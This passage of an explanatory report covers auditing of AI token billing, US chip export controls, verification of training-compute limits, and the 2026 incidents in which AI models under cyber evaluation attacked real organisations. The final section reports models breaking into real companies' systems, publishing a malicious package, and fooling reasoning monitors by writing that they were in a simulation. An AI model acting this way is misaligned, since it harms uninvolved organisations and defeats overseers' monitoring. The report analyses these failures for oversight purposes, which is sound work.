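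To detect this, the broker and provider both sign a record when the provider accepts a call, and the auditor matches these records one to one with the receipts. Anyone who has kept a signed record can send it straight to the auditor, so the broker can't hide a call just by leaving it off the bill. The auditor can therefore check whether the bill is complete as well as accurate. But if everyone who knew about a call kept quiet, the auditor would have no record to match.

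With signed receipts, the system handled between 94.4 and 107.4 per cent as many requests as it did without them. Values above 100 per cent presumably reflect variation between runs. Each request needed 54 to 66 milliseconds of extra processing outside the model. TokenProv can also use mathematical proofs, which the provider can postpone producing until someone asks for an audit. In a test with eight calls, postponing the proofs cut the immediate delay from 1.2 seconds to under 9 milliseconds.

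The auditor rejected all 1,600 false claims the researchers tried. That is encouraging, but they designed both the system and the attacks, and TokenProv has not yet handled a commercial provider's traffic.

### Changing what customers pay for

Pricing tokens differently could remove some of the incentive to inflate their count. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that the gain from re-splitting text disappears only if the provider charges for each token in proportion to its number of characters. "Damascus" has eight characters, so the customer would pay the same whether the provider split it into two tokens or four.

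Charging by the character instead of the token need not reduce a provider's average profit. If its tokens average four characters and it charges $10 per million tokens, it could charge $2.50 per million characters and earn about the same. Its margin would vary with the text, because a one-character token costs about as much to generate as a ten-character one but would bring in a tenth of the revenue. Text with many short tokens, such as some computer code, could become less profitable.

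Charging by the character doesn't solve the problem of hidden reasoning, since a provider could overstate hidden characters as easily as hidden tokens. Customers could refuse to pay for anything they can't see, or pay a fixed price per task, but both arrangements create other incentives.

| What the customer pays for | How a dishonest provider could still gain |
|---|---|
| All tokens | Invent hidden tokens, pad the text or re-split it |
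| All characters | Invent hidden text or pad |
| Visible characters only | Pad the answer or do too little hidden reasoning |
| A fixed price per task | Do too little reasoning or use a cheaper model |

With a fixed price, the customer has to check the quality of the answer instead of the token count. That is fairly easy for a program that can be run against tests, but much harder for legal advice or a summary of a long report. Artola Velasco and colleagues mention a separate proposal to pay providers according to performance, which would reward good answers directly. The customer and provider would then need to agree on a measure of performance that the provider can't manipulate.

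## Compute providers under export licences and training limits

The US government limits what sellers of AI computing may supply, even to customers willing to pay for more. The sellers include chip makers such as Nvidia, manufacturers that build chips into servers, and cloud companies that rent out time on those servers. One kind of limit restricts how many chips may go to whom. Another, so far only proposed, would cap how much computing a customer may use to train one model.

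A compute provider that exceeded an export licence or a training limit would actually be delivering more than it was authorised to. The seller earns more, and the buyer has no reason to complain because it gets what it paid for. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Department of Commerce, oversees chip exports.

| Measure | What it would limit or require | Status in early December 2026 |
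|---|---|---|
| Rule on H200-class chips | Sales to China | In force since 15 January |
| Rule on remote access | Chips for overseas data centres that rent a lot of computing to Chinese companies | In force since 19 November |
| Chip Security Act | Location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported chips | Proposed, as part of the annual defence bill |
| AI Overwatch Act | A ban of at least 18 months on selling more advanced chips to China | Proposed, as part of the same bill |
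| Remote Access Security Act | Licences for remote access itself | Passed by the House only |
| Cap on operations in one training run | The size of the run | Proposed by researchers |

### Licence terms for sales to China

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed it would refuse a licence to sell China a chip as powerful as Nvidia's H200. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review if the seller meets certain conditions.

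The first condition is that the chip's *total processing performance*, or TPP, must be below 21,000. TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H200 has a TPP of about 16,000. There is also a limit on how fast the chip can exchange data with its memory.

The second condition is a quota that limits the processing performance exported to China and Macau to 50 per cent of what US customers have received from the same product since its launch. If Nvidia had shipped 1.4 million H200s to US customers, it could export up to 700,000.

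That quota could be worth tens of billions of dollars. Reuters' *US approves Nvidia H200 exports to China with some conditions* reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s at about $27,000 each, or $54 billion in total. Saif Khan, a former White House technology official, estimated that the rule would allow about 2 million of these chips into China.

The applicant reports both its exports to China and its American sales, so it could exceed the quota by understating the exports or overstating the sales. Overstating American sales by 200,000 chips would raise the quota by 100,000 chips, worth $2.7 billion at the reported price. The bureau says it will routinely confirm the relevant figures by any method it considers appropriate. It could compare them with export filings and American customers' purchase records. Even accurate sales figures could mislead if an American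 buyer later sent its chips abroad, because those chips would still have raised the quota.

An outside laboratory must also review every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory may test a sample it selects itself, and it certifies that the chips are no more powerful than stated in the application. It must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee.

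This is better than a test by the seller, but the exporter still picks the laboratory. Factories in Gujarat also picked their auditors, and the auditors reported more truthfully when someone else made the choice. The bureau can disqualify a laboratory at any time, but the rule does not require anyone to recheck its measurements. The test also covers only what the chips can do, not how many China has already received or who will use them.

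The bureau relies mainly on customer checks. The applicant must confirm that the chips are not for military use and describe the buyer's physical security. It must also describe how the buyer will keep prohibited users from reaching the chips remotely, and list any expected remote users in China, Russia and six other places. Most of this information comes from the buyer, so Nvidia would be passing on the buyer's account of its own customers. Khan told Reuters that the administration would struggle to enforce these checks on Chinese cloud companies.

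The overseer's own incentives may have weakened the checks. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) reports that President Trump imposed a 25 per cent duty on imports of certain advanced chips the day before the rule took effect. He had earlier said he would allow the H200 sales in exchange for a 25 per cent fee, so the government stood to gain from them. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three unnamed people, that the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. That pressure would have left them less time to test applicants' figures.

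Few chips seem to have been exported so far. Kessler told Congress on 14 July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August China let in a limited number for the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, each company was understood to have a US-licensed allowance of up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. The US rule still presumes that licences for Chinese companies' sites in other countries will be refused, so the two companies may have been unable to use much of their allowance.

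Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s to China by late November, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, so the 50 per cent quota has hardly been tested. The harder problem for the bureau has been chips that reach Chinese users without a licence or that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

### Renting chips in another country

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting one in Malaysia and sending it work over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) set new limits on this in November. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. The rule exempts computing for commercial recommender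 systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products.

A large amount means more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 750 H100 or H200 chips according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres are linked if they are networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole.

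Without that provision, a cloud company could put 700 chips in each of three buildings and let one Chinese customer use all 2,100. But a customer that rents 700 chips from each of three unconnected companies would apparently stay below the threshold at every one, and no single company would see the total.

The rule also covers chips that are already installed. If a data centre in Singapore bought 5,000 chips for local customers and now wants to rent most of them to a Chinese company, it needs a licence for the change of use. Data centres that were already providing this much computing have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence, or they may face restrictions on future supplies.

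Export controls on computing rely on suppliers and data centres keeping records. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters should obtain and keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the doubt before shipping. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also counts computing used to train or supply models for restricted companies. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid it simply by hiring an intermediary to do the training.

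In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. A chip supplier that ignores obvious signs that a customer is Chinese therefore has a weaker excuse than exporters of Peruvian timber, who could say they had bought in good faith because the papers looked official. But the records still come from companies that profit from renting out computing power, and a customer can hide its owners behind layers of other companies.

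The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Chips for US-headquartered companies are exempt, on condition of monthly reports, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates faces a similar requirement with a narrower exemption.

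These controls still apply to the supply and use of the chips, not to the rental as such. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access that could seriously threaten US security. The House has passed the bill, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026), but it is not law.

### The Super Micro case

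Officials traditionally verify where exported chips are by reading shipping and purchase records and visiting the site where the buyer says it keeps the chips. Manufacturers also audit their customers. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with defeating these checks.

The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* identifies the three defendants as Wally Liaw, co-founder of an American server manufacturer, Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun, an outside broker. The announcement doesn't name the manufacturer, but The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that it is widely believed to be Super Micro, which Liaw co-founded in 1993. Prosecutors have not charged the company.

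According to the indictment, the defendants had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use, and a logistics firm repacked servers for shipment to China. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025, and the defendants allegedly diverted at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. They also allegedly deceived the manufacturer's auditors and a Commerce Department inspector about whether the servers were still in storage.

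The audit took place in August 2025, about three months after those shipments, and the government inspection came later. Even if an inspector had discovered immediately that the servers were missing, the servers would already have been in China. Peru's forest inspectors have the same problem when they arrive after the timber has gone, but they can still find the stumps. A warehouse visit only works if the inspector can tell whether the equipment on show is what the buyer ordered.

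Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice. His plea does not establish the guilt of Liaw or Chang, who are both presumed innocent. Liaw denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026), and the Justice Department described Chang as a fugitive in March.

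Super Micro says it has cut ties with all three. If the allegations are true, the manufacturer's compliance team was among the victims, although the company also received payment for the servers. A manufacturer that profits from sales has less reason to scrutinise a large customer than an inspector whose budget doesn't depend on them. The export conspiracy charge carries up to 20 years in prison, but that penalty deters only people who think somebody will check properly.

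### Signals from the chips themselves

A chip that can prove its location would make it harder to deceive a visiting inspector. One method uses the speed of signals in optical fibre, which is about 200 kilometres per millisecond.

1. The overseer, or someone it trusts, runs a server at a known place near the data centre where the chip should be.
2. The server sends the chip a random number over the internet.
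3. The chip signs the number with a secret key that belongs only to it, and sends it back.
4. The server measures how long the reply took.

If a chip answers a signal within 4 milliseconds, it can be no more than about 400 kilometres from the sender. A chip that should be in Singapore but is in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a signal sent from Singapore through fibre. The operator can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer.

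A slow reply is only a reason to investigate, since a congested network could also cause it. The method can't reliably tell which of two neighbouring countries a chip is in. It fails if somebody extracts the chip's secret key and puts it in another machine, and it shows nothing about a chip that is switched off. A chip in Singapore that a Chinese company is renting would pass the test.

The overseer can test a random sample of chips each day instead of all of them. If a buyer has 10,000 chips and has secretly sent 500 of them to China, a random sample of 59 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the missing chips. The overseer has to draw the sample from the manufacturer's list of serial numbers sold to that buyer, because a buyer who chooses which chips are tested will leave out the 500.

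Congress is considering whether to require something similar. The Chip Security Act, as drafted, would allow facility inspections, company attestations or location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). These options differ a lot in strength. An attestation is only the contractor's word, and the Super Micro case shows how an inspection might fail.

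In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the mandates. He had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

Nvidia's later actions support Foster's account. On 30 November, according to Eastland, it announced that foreign cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips must install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where the chips are so that US officials can audit them. The announcement makes it hard to argue that tracking is impossible, but it doesn't show that the software can withstand a customer who tries to defeat it. If it can, the software's records are independent of the data centre, though not of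 Nvidia, which profits from selling the chips.

The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Senate's version of the defence bill contained the Chip Security Act in November. According to Eastland, the last committee chairman whose approval the Act needed agreed in early December to include it in the final package. Congress still had to pass that package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

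Governments that host the data centres can provide other evidence. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. The data centres will report these figures themselves, but customs officers and electricity companies have their own figures to compare them with.

### How much computing a training run uses

Knowing where a chip is does not show what it is doing. To check a limit on training, an overseer would have to estimate how many arithmetic operations the chips have done:

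operations = chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds

*Utilisation* is the share of a chip's maximum speed that it achieves on useful work. It is well below 100 per cent because chips often wait for data from memory or from one another.

Suppose a cloud company rents a customer 10,000 chips for 30 days. Each chip can do 10^15 operations per second, and utilisation averages 40 per cent. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, so the total is

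10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Act does not prohibit training above this threshold, but it requires the developer, rather than the cloud company, to notify the European Commission and take extra safety measures. The US government issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, which would have controlled exports of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

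The November rule on remote access limits capacity instead of total operations. At the same speed and utilisation, 750 chips would take about 400 days to do what 10,000 chips do in 30. A customer below the threshold could still complete a large training run given enough time.

If a future licence let the cloud company provide at most 6 × 10^24 operations for one run, the customer with 10,000 chips would reach that limit after about 17 days. At $2 per chip per hour, stopping then would cost the cloud company about $6 million in rent for the rest of the month.

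The company could carry on for the full 30 days and enter utilisation of 20 per cent in its log instead of 40. The logged total would then be 5.2 × 10^24, within the limit. The number of chips and hours in the log would be correct and match the customer's invoice. As with the British tagging bills, an official who checked only the quantities and the arithmetic would find nothing wrong.

### Evidence that could contradict the log

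Electricity use is the most obvious independent record. If the data centre draws 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 10,000 chips use about 10,000 megawatt-hours in 30 days. A log that listed only 5,000 chips, or only 15 days, would account for half of that.

Power use is a weaker check on utilisation, because a chip that spends much of its time waiting can draw nearly as much power as one doing more useful arithmetic. The overseer could run known workloads on the same equipment to learn how much power it draws at 20 and 40 per cent utilisation. Even then, an unusual reading might have an innocent cause, such as a different model design or a hot month.

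Network traffic can give a better idea of how fast training is going. The chips typically process a batch of text, exchange their results over the network, update the model and start again. This produces a regular pattern of traffic, and a sensor could count the repetitions without reading the data.

The overseer can convert the count into operations using the rule of thumb that training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter (a number the model learns) for each token of text. A model with 100 billion parameters and batches of 10 million tokens needs about 6 × 10^18 operations per step. In the example, 10,000 chips would complete a step every 1.5 seconds at 40 per cent utilisation, or every 3 seconds at 20 per cent. If the log records 20 per cent but the traffic repeats every 1.5 seconds, the log or the stated size of the model is wrong.

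The amount of training text provides another check. This model could process about 17 trillion tokens in the month at 40 per cent utilisation, but only 8.6 trillion at 20 per cent. If the cloud company's log showed 20 per cent, a developer that told investors or regulators it had used 17 trillion would contradict the log. The rule of thumb is less accurate for some designs, and an overseer would have to know which parameters the model uses for each token.

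A chip count doesn't show utilisation, but it sets an upper limit on the computing done. Ten thousand chips working perfectly for 30 days could do no more than 2.6 × 10^25 operations. An overseer that distrusts the log could assume high utilisation unless the provider proves otherwise, just as a regulator might assume high emissions when a factory's monitor stops reporting. This would remove the gain from keeping poor records, but it would also overstate the computing done by an honest provider whose chips were slow.

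The overseer also needs to specify which operations count. Many chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a provider could halve the reported total for an 8-bit run by calculating it from the 16-bit speed. A developer could also split one run equally between two cloud companies. Each company would truthfully report half the total, and an overseer would need both logs to add them up.

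### From snapshots inside chips to six layers

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) is the origin of much of the research on verifying training limits. Its title refers to a language model called Chinchilla. Shavit proposes a system with these steps:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's *weights*, the same learned numbers as its parameters, in a form that an inspector can retrieve later.
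2. The developer keeps enough information about the training run, including the data and settings, to show how it produced those weights.
3. Inspectors retrieve snapshots from a sample of chips and check that the developer's records explain them, which can involve repeating part of the training.
4. The overseer tracks chips through the supply chain so that nobody can build up a large unlisted stock.

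Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 10,000 of them for a run it never declared. Inspectors who check 29 chips at random have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one that took part. If they do, the company would have to explain a snapshot that matches none of its records. This sampling tests whether the company's list of training runs is complete.

Shavit assumes that the company owns the chips and keeps the training records, but can't rewrite the built-in software or erase the snapshots. This requires an overseer who can trust the chip maker. The last step, keeping a register of chips, also has to work, because inspectors can't sample a chip they don't know exists. The diversion alleged in the Super Micro case began with paperwork that named the wrong user, and a register that relied on such paperwork would have been wrong from the start.

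*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim, Tim Fist, Janet Egan and colleagues, assigns most of the work to cloud companies, which would secure the computing, keep records of who uses it, verify customers' claims and cut off those who break the rules. Heim and colleagues argue that a cloud company can often tell a large training run from other work, and estimate its size, without reading the customer's code or data. It can do this from information it already has about how many chips the customer is using, for how long and how the chips communicate.

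Having cloud companies report on their customers is much easier to introduce than new chips. It assumes that the cloud company controls the hardware and the logs and will report honestly on a customer who might not be honest. That assumption is reasonable when the customer is hiding something that could embarrass the cloud company, but poor when both profit from a longer run, as in the example with the false utilisation figure. A developer that owns its data centres has no cloud company to report on it.

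President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI took a step in this direction by directing the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained very large models. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The customer records in the November 2026 rule overlap with what Heim and colleagues wanted, but they cover the customer's identity and capacity, not the operations in each run.

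*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, considers the harder case of countries that distrust one another but agree to limit AI development. It assumes that each country controls its own data centres and logs and might use that control to cheat. It therefore proposes six largely independent layers of checks. One is security built into the chips. Two use separate devices attached to the chips, such as network taps and power sensors. The other three rely on people, for example through whistleblower protection programmes.

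If three layers each had a 40 per cent chance of missing a violation, and failed independently, all three would miss it only about 6 per cent of the time. But the layers may not be independent, just as the two estimates of quarry volumes in Jharkhand were not. If a network tap and a chip's own report both depended on the same manufacturer's software, a single flaw could defeat both. Baker and colleagues caution that many of these technologies have yet to be built or tested against determined opponents.

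Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already reports where chips are, and prototypes from 2025 can recompute a sample of a model's outputs to check which model produced them. Neither measures how much computing went into a training run. A more ambitious design from 2025, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would put a separate processor next to each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor would monitor how the operator used the chip and could enforce a limit on training. Its designers want it to be open to inspection so that each country can check for itself how it works.

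### Whose device to trust

Security built into the chip covers every new chip automatically, sits close to the computation and is hard for a data centre to remove. But a flaw in the design might affect millions of chips at once, and replacing them could take years. Chips already in use may not have the necessary features. The overseer also has to trust the manufacturer, and a manufacturer such as Nvidia earns more when it sells more chips.

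Buyers worry instead that a chip able to report its location might also let a foreign government spy on them or switch it off. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any back doors. A tracking requirement could push these buyers towards Chinese chips, which no American overseer can monitor.

Sensors that belong to the overseer, similar to the Crown Estate's black boxes on dredgers, avoid some of these problems. The overseer can open them, repair them and fit them to old chips. However, the company running the data centre still controls the building. It could run some cables past the network tap or power some chips from a generator, so the overseer would need inspections to confirm that the sensors cover everything.

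Better sensors also reveal more about the customer. Power and traffic patterns can show when a company trains a model and perhaps how large it is, and a tap that reads the traffic could expose the model itself. Repeating part of a training run requires access to the training data, which may include medical records or other people's private messages. Shavit and Baker both look for ways to confirm that a run followed the rules without letting inspectors leave with the details, for example by doing the checks in a closed facility that both sides trust.

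Customer checks reduce privacy even without sensors. Under the November rule, a cloud company may have to tell its chip supplier who owns its customers. Some of those customers will have nothing to do with China, and the supplier may do business with the cloud company's rivals. Sending the names directly to the government would protect the cloud company better, but the supplier would then know less about where its chips were going.

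## External evaluators of AI models and the 2026 breaches

Before releasing a new model, AI companies often ask outside evaluators to find out how much harm it could do. Some evaluators test whether the model can break into computer networks. In the first half of 2026, several of these tests went further than anyone had authorised. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google got into the systems of real organisations during exercises built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks.

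The AI company is the overseer here, and the evaluator is the contractor. Unlike most contractors in the earlier cases, Irregular doesn't seem to have gained anything from exceeding its scope. Anthropic and Irregular attribute the breaches to a misconfiguration, and neither their accounts nor the press reports show a profit motive. Higher penalties would do little to prevent this kind of violation, as with the quarry lessee who misread a boundary.

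### Tests that ask a model to attack

A common test is the *capture-the-flag* challenge. An evaluator builds the network of a fictional company and hides a secret, called the flag, on one of its machines. The model receives written instructions, called a prompt, and tries to break in and retrieve the flag. Each attempt, called a *run*, produces a transcript of the model's reasoning and actions.

Anthropic began these tests in February 2025 with 40 challenges, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It also uses outside partners because they offer more varied scenarios than it could build alone. To find out what a model can do without the safeguards that normally stop its released models from helping with cyberattacks, Anthropic removes them for the tests, which is safe only if the model can't reach real systems.

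The scope of such a test has to appear in both the agreement between the AI company and the evaluator and the model's prompt. The model doesn't see the agreement, so a limit that appears only there doesn't affect its behaviour. A commentary in SC Media compares the agreement to one for a penetration test, in which a security firm attacks a customer's network with permission. In a penetration test agreement, the two sides list the targets and excluded systems, specify the credentials, state when the testers must stop, and agree how long to keep the evidence.

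Evaluators have reasons to give a model more freedom and to spend less time checking its surroundings. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular argues that internet access is sometimes critical because real attackers use the internet, and a test without it may be a poor guide to real attacks. Evaluators also work fast. Before a model's release, Irregular typically runs at least thousands of simulations in about 48 to 72 hours. A striking result also gives an evaluator something to publish, which may help it win customers or funding. None of this shows that Irregular cut corners to make money, but another evaluator under the same pressures might.

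### Real companies and fictional targets

Four of the known incidents involved Anthropic's model Claude. In one, Irregular had given its fictional company a name that matched a real website's address. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company on the internet and attacked it in four runs. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's live data.

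In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public library of Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. In a third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

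The fourth incident was the earliest, but Anthropic found it last. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that OpenAI and Meta also had incidents in Irregular's tests. OpenAI's model compromised a website that had the same name as the fictional target. Constantin (2026) adds in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems.

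| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | The earliest known incident, with Claude Opus 4.6 |
| From April | The other three incidents at Anthropic |
| May | Gemini gets into three companies' systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in a separate test |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins to review its transcripts and stops all its cyber tests |
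| 24 July | Anthropic has identified three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and starts contacting the three organisations |
| Late July | Irregular tells the AI companies affected |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its findings |
| By 7 August | OpenAI and Meta have confirmed incidents |
| August | Anthropic finds the fourth incident |
| September | Anthropic discloses the fourth incident, and Google confirms its own |

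Anthropic started looking for breaches only after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. Until then, neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the test machines were online. Anthropic reached two of the first three victims before it published, and neither victim had noticed the intrusion. The Python library's automatic security system removed the malicious package, but apparently nobody traced it to a test of an AI model.

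### What a sample would have found

Unlike the Ministry of Justice when it paid for electronic tagging, Anthropic had a detailed record of what had happened in every test, but it had not examined most of that record. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it monitored some high-risk tests live but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

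In July it searched 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found six in which a model had broken into real systems, or one in every 23,501. Irregular estimates that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. A random sample would probably have missed violations this rare, as the formula from the first section shows.

| Share of runs checked | Number of runs | Chance of including at least one of the six |
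|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1,410 | 6 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 14,101 | 47 per cent |
| 39 per cent | about 55,000 | 95 per cent |

These figures assume that a reviewer who opens one of the six transcripts recognises the violation. Irregular explains that this is hard because attacks are the assigned task in a cyber test and fill the transcript, and because a model usually went out of scope only late in a run, often after hundreds of steps. If reviewers recognised half of the violations they saw, the chance of catching at least one with a 10 per cent sample would fall from 47 to about 26 per cent.

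Finding one incident would probably have led Anthropic to search all the runs, so the chance of finding at least one matters most. Without that full search, a 10 per cent sample would have given a very incomplete picture. It would have had a 34 per cent chance of including the attack on the company with the matching name, which took place in four runs, and a 10 per cent chance of including each of the other two incidents, which took one run each. The chance of including all three was about 0.3 per cent.

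### The transcripts that the first search left out

Even a check of all 141,006 runs could not have found the fourth incident, because its run wasn't among them. Anthropic says in its September assessment that it had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and that the agent missed a set in which Claude also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and discovered the January attack in it.

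The problem with the July set was completeness rather than accuracy. The set depended on Anthropic's beliefs about which tests could have reached the internet, and a wrong belief about internet access had allowed the breaches.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as in July. These included tests unrelated to hacking and records from the training of its models. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 per cent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

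Finding the four known incidents is reassuring, but it is a small test of the method. A search that missed a third of such incidents would still find all four about 20 per cent of the time. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it designed the search. Claude never reviewed the 472 million transcripts that the first scan passed over, so the second stage could not catch incidents that the first had missed.

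Having Claude review Claude may also be risky. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run, and they missed the Mythos 5 attack. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitors accepted this.

Anthropic had made a similar mistake. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said the models had attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the exercise. By September it thought it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its researchers had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says its models were reckless and tended to misread evidence in ways that let them continue.

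A transcript is therefore good evidence of what a model did but weaker evidence of why. Overseers can use its list of commands and connections much as they would use the black box on a dredger, while the model's explanations are more like a statement from the ship's master.

### One issue or several incidents

Irregular and Anthropic give accounts that are hard to fit together.

| | Anthropic | Irregular |
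|---|---|---|
| Number of incidents | Four, and the first three each had a different fictional scenario | One underlying issue, from a single scenario |
| Limits in the instructions | Nothing about which systems were in scope | The target's name and its addresses inside the test network |
| Internet access | The prompt said there was none, because of a misunderstanding between the companies | Unintentionally available |
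| The models' part | Biased reasoning and recklessness | Nothing notable about any particular model |

Irregular and Anthropic may disagree about the numbers partly because they count different things, as Symantec and Google did when Symantec counted 127 certificates and Google counted 30,000. Irregular counts causes and says that all the public disclosures refer to the "same underlying issue", while Anthropic counts attacks on separate organisations. One wrong network setting could easily lead to several break-ins.

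But this doesn't explain how a single scenario could have led to incidents that Anthropic says took place in different scenarios. Irregular's account is mainly about the company with the matching name, and its remark about a single scenario fits that incident well, but not the malicious package or the research model's scan of 9,000 targets.

The difference over the instructions matters more because it affects who was at fault. Irregular says models went after the real company "despite receiving no such instructions". In its account, the model knew where the target was and went elsewhere. Anthropic says none of the four prompts limited where Claude could look for the flag. Both statements could be literally true if the instructions gave the target's address but didn't forbid attacks on anything else. Anthropic has published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, but not the instructions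 for the incident that Irregular describes in most detail.

Each company benefits if its own account is believed. An evaluator seems more reliable if the fault was in one scenario rather than in its system, and an AI company looks better if the cause was a supplier's misconfiguration rather than a reckless model. Anthropic's later account of the model's role is more credible than its July account because it is less flattering to Anthropic.

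Irregular was slow to disclose the extent of the problem. On 7 August its spokesperson declined to tell Martin whether any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had been affected, because the investigation was ongoing. When Google's incident became public six weeks later, Irregular confirmed that the incident was part of the same issue and that it had told the affected developers in late July. It therefore presumably knew about Google's incident when its spokesperson declined to answer.

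Irregular may have owed its clients confidentiality, and it says it waited for all the relevant customers to comment before publishing its own account. This implies that no customers were involved other than those that commented. But for seven weeks after Anthropic's announcement, anyone else who used Irregular's tests had to take its word that there were no open issues. Governments and customers also rely on evaluators' test results, so they might have wanted to know too.

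### When the AI company controls the records

Irregular ran the test environment, and its customers had to find out what had happened there. When an evaluator examines the AI company itself, the company instead decides what the evaluator can see, and sometimes what the evaluator can publish.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has done this kind of work for years. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that donations fund METR and that it accepts no payment for its evaluations. That removes the conflict of interest that Gujarat's auditors had. But AI companies give METR access to their models and free use of them, and without that access it would have little to evaluate.

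In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of several AI companies, METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships influenced how it designed the project. METR offered companies a "silent exit option", which apparently let them withdraw without publicity, and set a fairly high bar for objecting to cuts that companies wanted. The report omits some interesting supporting details without noting the omissions. An earlier post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, stressed that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anyone or provided meaningful oversight.

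Its access to Anthropic has grown a lot during 2026.

| Work | What METR could use |
|---|---|
| Review of a risk report from February | Five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions |
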